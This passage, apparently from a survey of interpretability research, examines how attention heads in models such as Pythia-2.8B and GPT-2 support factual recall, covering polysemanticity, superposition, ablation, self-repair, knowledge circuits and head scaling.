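| L17H17 | Subject | Arizona, Tamil, Indian, Nigeria, Japanese | Countries, ethnicities, politicians |
| L13H31 | Relation | locations, cities, languages, professions | Location, positioning, places |
| L22H15 | Mixed | television, games, football, payment, radio | Communication, sports |
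| L23H22 | Mixed | Chinese, Greek, Japanese, French, Russian | Countries, languages, ethnicity |
| L26H8 | Mixed | van, Dutch, von, Las, Brazilian | Places, culture, universities |

L21H9 looked like a sport head on questions about athletes, apart from "fight" for the Colosseum, but here its list includes beer, coffee, guns and stocks. Researchers call a component with several apparently unrelated functions polysemantic. This property is easy to miss when a head is chosen for its work on one relation.

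L18H25, which writes "skating" for Jordan, seems to specialise in transport and consumer goods. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that it contributes to answers about sport because some sports words also belong to those categories, such as "golf", which is also a car, and "track", which can be a railway. It still ranks eighth among mixed heads by attribution for questions about sport and countries.

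These categories are rough. A token enters the list based on its highest value on any prompt, so one unusual prompt is enough to include it. The people who named the categories also knew which relation each head had served in the main experiments. But the lists are varied enough to show that "sport head" would be a poor general description of L21H9.

#### Attention head superposition

Chughtai and colleagues originally chose factual recall to look for attention head superposition, a hypothesis Adam Jermyn and others proposed in 2023. If a model needs more functions than it has heads, it could implement each function with a combination of heads, with each head taking part in several combinations.

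They give an example in which two heads, X and Y, change the scores of three possible answers, A, B and C. When X is active, it adds 1 to A and 2 to B and subtracts 2 from C. When Y is active, it adds 1 to A, subtracts 2 from B and adds 2 to C.

| The prompt calls for | Active heads | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

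The right answer wins each time. When the prompt calls for A, X favours B, and A wins only because Y cancels X's contribution to B. A researcher who studied only X would call it a B head and miss that it helps to produce A.

This design needs the prompt to decide which heads are active. For factual recall, the relation would have to turn attention to the subject up or down, and in Pythia-2.8B too few heads behaved this way for the idea to work as they had hoped. They therefore leave superposition as a hypothesis. The larger shifts in attention that the temporal study found make the design more plausible in newer models, but that study didn't look for combinations of this kind. (Jermyn and colleagues thought they had found a small example in a toy model, but later decided that it didn't quite qualify.)

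#### Components that span several heads

If heads share functions, researchers may do better to divide the weights in some way other than by head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this for a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Training favours a decomposition in which only a few pieces are needed on any given input and the rest can be removed, in any combination, without changing the model's output. An adversarial search looks for combinations whose removal does change the output.

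In the attention layer that the paper examines most closely, most query and key pieces have some weight in every head. The paper rightly treats this as weak evidence, because the method splits the joined matrices of all heads and a random piece would also cover several heads.

An ablation gives better evidence that a single component supports the same behaviour in more than one head. In this layer, head 1 attends mostly to the previous token, and several other heads do so less strongly. In several of these heads, one query piece and one key piece interact strongly at short distances. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces had very little effect.

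The paper uses "superposition" only for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads they use, and heads can share one behaviour without meeting that condition. None of its three case studies on attention involves factual recall, and Pythia-2.8B is about 40 times as large as the model they use. Applying the method to recall would show whether, for example, L16H20 and L21H9 contain two parts of one "sport" component.

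#### Probes on separate heads

The relation probes that Popovič and Färber trained on Llama and Qwen models provide some evidence for treating heads separately. The probes reached about 90 per cent accuracy with each head's whole output, and about 65 per cent with only what each head carried from the last token of the first-mentioned entity.

Keeping the heads' outputs separate improved results in both cases. Probes on the undivided attention state scored 84 to 87 per cent in the Llama models and 75 per cent in Qwen. When Popovič and Färber summed what all heads carried from the entity, accuracy fell from about 65 to about 60 per cent. Part of this advantage may come from having more numbers to choose from. The probe selects 3,000 for each relation, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, so separate outputs offer 32 times as many candidates. Splitting the attention output at random into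 32 parts would be a useful control.

In a harder test with 16 relations, accuracy varied widely. For the Llama-3.1-8B probe, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99 per cent for the constellation a star belongs to and 40 per cent for "part of". The probe tended to be more precise on relations for which it relied on fewer heads.

These results measure how well a trained classifier, or probe, can recognise a relation. Popovič and Färber note that their scores for heads and tokens explain the probe's decision, not the language model's computation. Even if a probe needs only a few heads to recognise "constellation", the model may use different heads to name the constellation.

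#### How head roles change during training

In *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues followed heads through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with public snapshots. They used 40 snapshots and the finished model, with ten relations. For each token of a factual sentence, they traced the components that contributed most to predicting it. They then sorted heads by the tokens they helped to predict:

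- **General heads** contribute to tokens throughout the sentence.
- **Entity heads** contribute mainly to the tokens of the subject and the answer.
- **Relation-answer heads** contribute to the answers for a particular relation.
- **Answer-specific heads** contribute to the answers for individual facts.

Of the model's 1,024 heads, 113 were active in the first snapshot and 423 in the finished model. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99.

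These roles don't correspond to Chughtai and colleagues' three kinds of head. A relation-answer head helps predict the answers for one relation, but it could read them from the subject, the relation or both. The study therefore can't show when subject heads or relation heads appear during training.

A head's role in recall can apparently change long after the model has learned the facts. Answer-specific heads changed most. The overlap between their sets in the last snapshot and the finished model was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. Hakimi and colleagues describe that snapshot as the one just before the final model, but it was taken after 838 billion tokens of training and the finished model was trained on 2.7 trillion, so the heads had plenty of time to change.

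The definition may exaggerate the turnover. With 12 to 20 facts for each relation and a threshold of 10 per cent, an answer-specific head typically contributes to only one or two facts per relation. A small change in one contribution can add a head to the group or remove it. Comparing two sets of prompts on the same snapshot would show how much of the turnover is noise.

#### Attribution by source in current models

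Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, apply a similar split by source to Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They look for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text, not from what the model learned in training. To answer the question, the model must understand the one sentence that contains the information, not just copy a matching word. For example, a head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the name of a character the text connects with the tower.

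For each head, they add up its contributions to the answer's logit from the relevant sentence, and subtract its contributions from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length:

$$S_h = \sum_{j \in \text{sentence}} A_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{sentence}} A_j$$

Here $n$ is the length of the sentence and $N$ is the length of the whole text. The calculation omits the final normalisation. The subtraction removes contributions that a head makes wherever it attends, such as a general preference for common names. A similar subtraction could help separate subject-specific contributions from general ones in factual recall.

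In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads with the highest scores reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an older method, which gives high scores to heads that attend to the token the model then outputs, reduced it to 0.292. Disabling random heads made little difference. Scoring what a head writes worked much better in this model than scoring only what it attends to, but in Gemma-3-27B, a version of the score that used attention alone found heads that did more damage when disabled.

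The high-scoring heads matter as a group, but the score is a poor guide to which ones matter individually. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, the two top-10 lists shared only 2 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B. The lists of important heads in Pythia-2.8B also rest on direct attribution, so an individual head's place in them may be similarly unreliable.

Disabling these heads left accuracy close to normal on a combined test of city–country questions, other well-known facts and simple arithmetic. This suggests that retrieving an answer from a text and recalling a stored fact depend on largely different heads. But Gema and colleagues disabled each head by replacing its query with an average query, which changes only where the head attends and leaves its OV map intact. A head like L22H17, which attends to Michael Jordan's name whatever the question, could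 therefore still write "basketball". Removing the heads' outputs would be a stronger test of whether recalling stored facts depends on them.

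## How much of correct recall a few heads account for

Ranking heads by their contribution to the right answer doesn't show how much of recall the top heads account for. For example, Geva and colleagues found readable mappings in 150 heads of GPT-2 XL, but we can't tell from that count whether the model needs all of them or only five.

The phrase "account for" can refer to any of four measurements, which can give completely different results for the same head. Suppose a model has to choose between "Italy" and "Spain". Heads A and B each add 2 to the logit of "Italy" and nothing to that of "Spain", and the MLPs add 4 to both. The model chooses "Italy", whose logit is 8, over "Spain", whose logit is 4.

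| Question | What researchers do | Result for head A |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the answer's logit does the head supply? | Add up its direct logit attribution | 25 per cent |
| What does the model lose without the head? | Remove its output | Nothing: "Italy" still wins, 6 to 4 |
| How well does the model do with only this head? | Remove everything else | Perfectly: "Italy" wins, 2 to 0 |
| What does the model gain if the head is stronger? | Double its output | Nothing: "Italy" wins, 10 to 4, as it did before |

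Head A alone is enough to produce the right answer, but the model also gets the answer right without it, and the head contributes a quarter of the answer's logit. A claim that a few heads explain recall therefore means little unless it specifies how their contribution was measured.

### Shares of the correct logit

Chughtai and colleagues added up the direct logit attribution of each kind of component in Pythia-2.8B over their whole dataset. Subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and the MLPs 30 per cent. They measured the logit relative to the average over the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the prediction.

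Attention heads thus supply more than two thirds of the total, but these shares are for whole classes of heads, and the paper doesn't give the number of heads in each class. Among the ten heads with the largest attribution on each prompt, 37 per cent were subject heads, 33 per cent relation heads and 30 per cent mixed heads. Subject heads are the most common of the three, yet they supply the smallest share of the logit.

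Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that lower the correct answer's logit, so their published percentages are shares of the total support for that answer rather than of its final logit. For example, if some components add 12 to the logit and others subtract 2, the final logit is 10. A head that adds 3 then supplies 25 per cent of the support but 30 per cent of the final logit.

The logit also includes contributions that don't help the model choose between candidates. Relation heads and MLPs together supply 54 per cent of the support, but they promote countries in general, so they do little to put "Italy" ahead of "Spain".

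### Damage when heads are removed

Chughtai and colleagues also tested each kind of component in turn by cutting only its direct path to the logits, so later components still received its output. The table shows how much this raised the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer.

| Relation | Loss before | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
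|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| is from the country of | 1.16 | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
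| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

How much subject heads matter depends on the relation. For the sport an athlete plays, removing them raises the loss from 0.68 to 0.79 and lowers the probability of the correct answer from about 51 to 45 per cent. For the country a landmark is in, the loss rises from 0.51 to 1.79 and the probability falls from about 60 to 17 per cent.

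Removing subject heads raises the loss by about 3.1 for a food's main nutrient and 1.3 for countries, so in absolute terms these heads matter more for nutrients. The percentage increases, 191 per cent for nutrients and 250 per cent for countries, can be misleading because the nutrient loss starts higher, at 1.60.

The relation heads have a large effect in most rows, even though they carry little information about the subject, because the loss depends on the answer's probability among all the words in the vocabulary. Without these heads, "Italy" loses much of its advantage over words that aren't countries, so its probability falls even if it still ranks above every other country.

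Chughtai and colleagues conclude that removing any of the four kinds significantly harms performance on every relation. This seems too strong for relation heads on nutrients, where removal lowers the probability only from about 20 to 17 per cent. They also tested only 6 to 15 subjects per relation and did not compare the results with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. Removing one kind may do more damage than removing another partly because the first contains more heads.

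### Self-repair

Chughtai and colleagues cut only the direct paths because a model can partly compensate for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the final position with that layer's output on a different prompt, and recorded how the logit of the model's original top token changed. They repeated this with 15 different replacement prompts.

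With the final normalisation held fixed, the change in the logit has two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = -D_c + \sum_{k} (D'_k - D_k)$$

Here $D_c$ is the direct contribution of the removed component $c$. For each later component $k$, $D_k$ is its direct contribution in the original run and $D'_k$ its contribution after the removal. (The formula assumes that the replacement output contributes nothing to the answer, which was roughly true on average.)

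McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. We would expect a drop at least as large as that contribution if later components only depended on the removed layer, but they also compensated for its loss. In the middle layers, where this self-repair was strongest, later components restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. If such a layer contributes 2 to the logit of "Italy" and is removed, later components add back about 1.4. The logit then falls by only about 0.6, so an ordinary ablation would show less than a third of the layer's direct contribution.

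#### Two kinds of compensation

McGrath and colleagues found that two processes produce this result. In one, which they named the Hydra effect, a later attention layer contributes more than it normally would. When they removed the attention output of layer 18 on one prompt, for instance, the contribution of attention in layer 20 rose substantially, while the contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed.

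The other process involves late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading token. After the layer is removed, that logit is smaller, so these MLPs subtract less from it. This offsets part of the loss, even though no component replaces the missing layer's contribution.

Attention provides much of the compensation after removals in earlier layers, but at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it comes from the MLPs. High compensation for a late layer is therefore weak evidence that other heads hold a second copy of the fact.

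Earlier work on GPT-2 Small suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But this Chinchilla model self-repairs even though its developers trained it without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might occasionally break a component, which would favor models that can compensate.

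The 70 per cent figure comes from removing whole layers, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a single head. At every layer after 13, the compensation was on average smaller than the lost contribution, so ordinary ablation can still detect an important layer while understating its direct contribution.

Self-repair may also explain why Elhelo and Geva's ablations did so little damage to some relations in Llama-3.1 70B. Measuring the remaining heads' direct contributions before and after ablation would test this.

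Cutting only the direct path avoids self-repair, but it understates any head that matters mainly because later heads read its output.

### The heads behind the sport answers

The Google DeepMind interpretability team found a clear example of such a head in Pythia-2.8B. They used path patching to find the components that directly affect which sport the model predicts for an athlete. For each attention head and MLP layer, they patched the direct path from its output at the final position to the logits, using its output from a prompt about an athlete from another sport. For example, they might patch a prompt about Tim Duncan, a basketball player, with outputs from one about George Brett, who played baseball. They then measured how much each patch changed the lead of "basketball" over "baseball".

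This measure cancels anything a component adds equally to both sports, so a relation head that promotes sports in general would score close to zero, even if the model needed it to answer with a sport at all. The team noticed that the model put considerable probability on "his" and "her" when the prompt didn't start with the golf example. Their test measures how the model picks among sports, while Chughtai and colleagues' loss also depends on whether it picks a sport.

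Relatively few components had a meaningful effect. The six heads with the largest effects mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise, they usually attended to the start of the prompt or to a line break, both of which are attention sinks.

To trace where these heads got their information, the team then swapped the output of each earlier component at the last name token, changing only what reached the logits through one head's OV circuit. Much of the effect of the second most important head, L21H9, and of the next four came from what the most important head, L16H20, had already written at the athlete's name. L16H20's own effect came mainly from the MLPs before it, and a smaller part came from earlier attention heads.

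Direct attribution counts only what L16H20 writes at the final position as that head's contribution. It attributes what L16H20 writes at the name to the five heads that read that output.

Averaging over several sports can also hide a head's importance for one of them. L19H24 was consistently important only for baseball players, but its average effect over all 1,500 athletes would make it look modestly useful for everyone.

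#### Why cutting the subject heads does so little for sports

In Pythia-2.8B, a probe built from the weights of head L16H20 identified the sport of 98 per cent of athletes, but cutting the direct paths of the subject heads, including L16H20, raised the loss on sports by only 17 per cent.

The results are compatible because the probe shows that L16H20's information is sufficient, whereas the ablation tests whether its direct contribution is necessary. Head A in the Italy example has the same properties.

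The model can manage without that contribution partly because of the other sport heads. Most of the leading sport heads are mixed heads, which also read the athlete's name. Cutting L16H20's direct path leaves its output at the name intact, so the mixed heads can still pick up the sport there and pass it to the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues cut the mixed heads' direct paths instead, the loss rose by 346 per cent, though some of that increase must come from the heads no longer promoting sports in general.

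The two tests also use different scales. The probe only has to rank the right sport above two others, while the loss depends on the exact probability of the answer. If "basketball" falls from 51 to 45 per cent, it probably remains the top answer, so a small rise in loss can leave accuracy unchanged. The DeepMind team's prompts, unlike those of Chughtai and colleagues, included a worked example, and they covered 1,500 athletes instead of 15.

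A better test of whether the model needs L16H20 would replace the head's output at both the name and the final position with its output for an athlete from another sport. If the model still gave the original sport, other heads must get it from the MLPs without relying on L16H20. If the model switched to the other sport, L16H20 would be much more important than the 17 per cent suggests.

### Keeping only a small circuit

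The experiments so far remove a few components and keep the rest. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, do the reverse. They treat GPT-2 Medium as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. An edge carries one node's output into another's input. They set each edge to zero in turn and delete it if the log-probability of the right answer falls by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit for the relation being tested.

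They build each circuit from facts the model already gets right, then test it on other facts about the same relation. The score is the share of facts for which the right answer is among the ten highest-ranked tokens. The table covers the four factual relations in their main results.

| Relation | Edges kept | Facts used to build the circuit: full model | Same facts: circuit | New facts: full model | New facts: circuit |
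|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Landmark to country | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country to language | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person to native language | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Yao and colleagues tested 14 relations, including some about grammar, common sense and social bias. On the facts used to build the circuits, the average score was 0.98 for the full model and 0.73 for the circuits. On new facts, the average was 0.44 for the full model and 0.47 for the circuits.

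Yao and colleagues describe the circuits as less than 10 per cent of the model, but their description of the graph implies about 81,000 edges, so even the largest circuit, with 573, would be under 1 per cent. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on every relation. This is a weak control, because deleting almost all of a model's connections at random would probably break it. Testing one relation's circuit on another relation, such as the landmark circuit on languages, would better show whether a circuit is specific to its relation.

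The results on new facts are harder to interpret than the averages suggest, because gains in some relations cancel large losses in others. For the colour of the inside of a fruit, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.13, while for countries' languages it rose from 0.16 to 0.75. Yao and colleagues suggest that the full model's other components add noise that the circuit leaves out. Alternatively, the circuit may promote common languages for almost any country. A list of ten widely spoken languages would contain the right answer for many countries, so this score can rise without better recall of individual facts. Counting only top-ranked answers would make the test much stricter.

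The result for capitals is also less impressive than the first score suggests. The circuit recovers every fact that Yao and colleagues used to build it, but none of the new ones. The full model gets none of the new facts either, so there was no correct recall for the circuit to preserve.

These circuits include MLPs as well as heads, so they don't show that a few heads are sufficient on their own. Yao and colleagues also tested the contribution of individual heads within a circuit. On the prompt "The official language of France is", removing a head that reads from the subject made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely. Removing a head that reads from the relation made words such as "a" and "that" more likely. These results match the division between subject heads and relation heads in Pythia.

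The useful heads can also change with the prompt. When Yao and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, new heads appeared in the circuit. For people's occupations, removing these heads lowered the model's score from 35 to 23, while removing randomly chosen heads lowered it to 32. A circuit found using a prompt without examples may therefore leave out heads that matter when examples are added.

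### Strengthening a few heads

If a head supports recall, strengthening it might produce more correct answers. The main experiments that test this use prompts containing a false statement, so the model's answer must follow either what it learned in training or what the prompt says.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave the model a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. They combined 248 countries with false capitals to make almost 63,000 prompts. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used 10,000 prompts on a wider range of facts. One example is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The table shows how scaling each group's chosen heads affected the true answer.

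| Study | Model | Heads | Change | True answer before | True answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | L10H7, L11H10 | Attention to the false answer × 5 | 4% | 50% |
| Ortu and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | L17H28, L20H18, L21H8 | Attention to the false answer × 5 | 30% | 50% |
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | L15H7 | Value vector scaled up | 43% | 50% |
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | L15H7 | Value vector × −0.7 | 43% | 4% |

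The two studies' percentages aren't comparable. Yu and colleagues counted how often the true capital appeared in the sentence the model generated. Ortu and colleagues compared the logits of the true and false answers, so the true answer could have the higher logit of the two without being the model's top token.

#### Heads that suppress the false answer

The large gain in GPT-2 Small comes from two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that attend to "Google" in the false statement and lower its logit, rather than from heads that retrieve the fact. They give "Apple" a lower logit than the average for their layers, so they don't favour the true answer directly. Lv and colleagues had found that the same two heads lower the probability of a country's name on questions about capitals.

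Ortu and colleagues found that these two heads supplied about 70 per cent of the head contributions that favoured the true answer over the false one. Removing both reduced the share of prompts on which the true answer scored higher than the false one from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. The three heads in Pythia-6.9B also attend strongly to the false answer.

Multiplying an attention weight by five takes any weight above 0.2 past 1, the highest value the model could produce by itself. Enough suppression of "Google" would put "Apple" ahead of it even if the model had never learned who developed the iPhone. Ortu and colleagues used only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, so the model did know them. But the 50 per cent figure measures how strongly these heads can suppress a competitor, and is only weak evidence of how well any head extracts the fact.

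It is also somewhat unclear which answer should count as correct. The prompt begins with "Redefine", so a model that answers "Google" is arguably following the instruction. An increase in "Apple" answers shows that the model relied more often on learned facts than on the prompt, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

#### A head for places

Yu and colleagues chose L15H7 in Pythia-1.4B because it consistently favoured the true capital over the false one. They call it a memory head. Scaling it up raised the share of true capitals only from 43 to 50 per cent. They suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough because the MLPs also store facts.

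Scaling the head by −0.7 had a much larger effect. The share of true capitals fell to 4 per cent, while the share of false ones rose from 26 to 86 per cent. Removing the head is equivalent to scaling it by zero, but a negative factor reverses its output, so the head counts against the answer it used to favour. The fall to 4 per cent therefore shows how much a researcher can change the model's answers using this head, but overstates how much the model loses without it.

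It is less clear whether L15H7 promotes "Warsaw" or suppresses "London". Yu and colleagues selected the head by the difference between the two logits, and either action would increase that difference. They also split its OV matrix into singular vectors and found many place names among the top tokens, which they take as evidence that the head promotes geographical information. The list does show that the head deals with places, but a singular vector has no fixed sign, so a head that lowers the logits of these names could produce the same list.

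The evidence that a memory head promotes facts is better in Pythia-2.8B. Yu and colleagues chose head L17H17, which Chughtai and colleagues independently identified as a subject head for countries (assuming both papers number heads the same way). Its output from the Colosseum includes "Italy" and "Rome", on a prompt with no false statement to suppress.

The effect of L15H7 didn't carry over to other kinds of fact. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact prompts, which also cover subjects such as companies and products, true and false answers both became less common and invalid answers became more common. L15H7 therefore looks specific to geography, since a head that generally promoted learned facts over the prompt should have helped with companies too.

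The same approach may be less effective in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced Ortu and colleagues' main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found much less specialisation among the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. If more heads share in suppressing a false answer, increasing two or three attention weights should have a smaller effect. Elhelo and Geva could still disrupt recall of capitals in the same model by removing 19 heads, so weak specialisation on Ortu and colleagues' task doesn't mean every kind of recall is equally spread out across heads.
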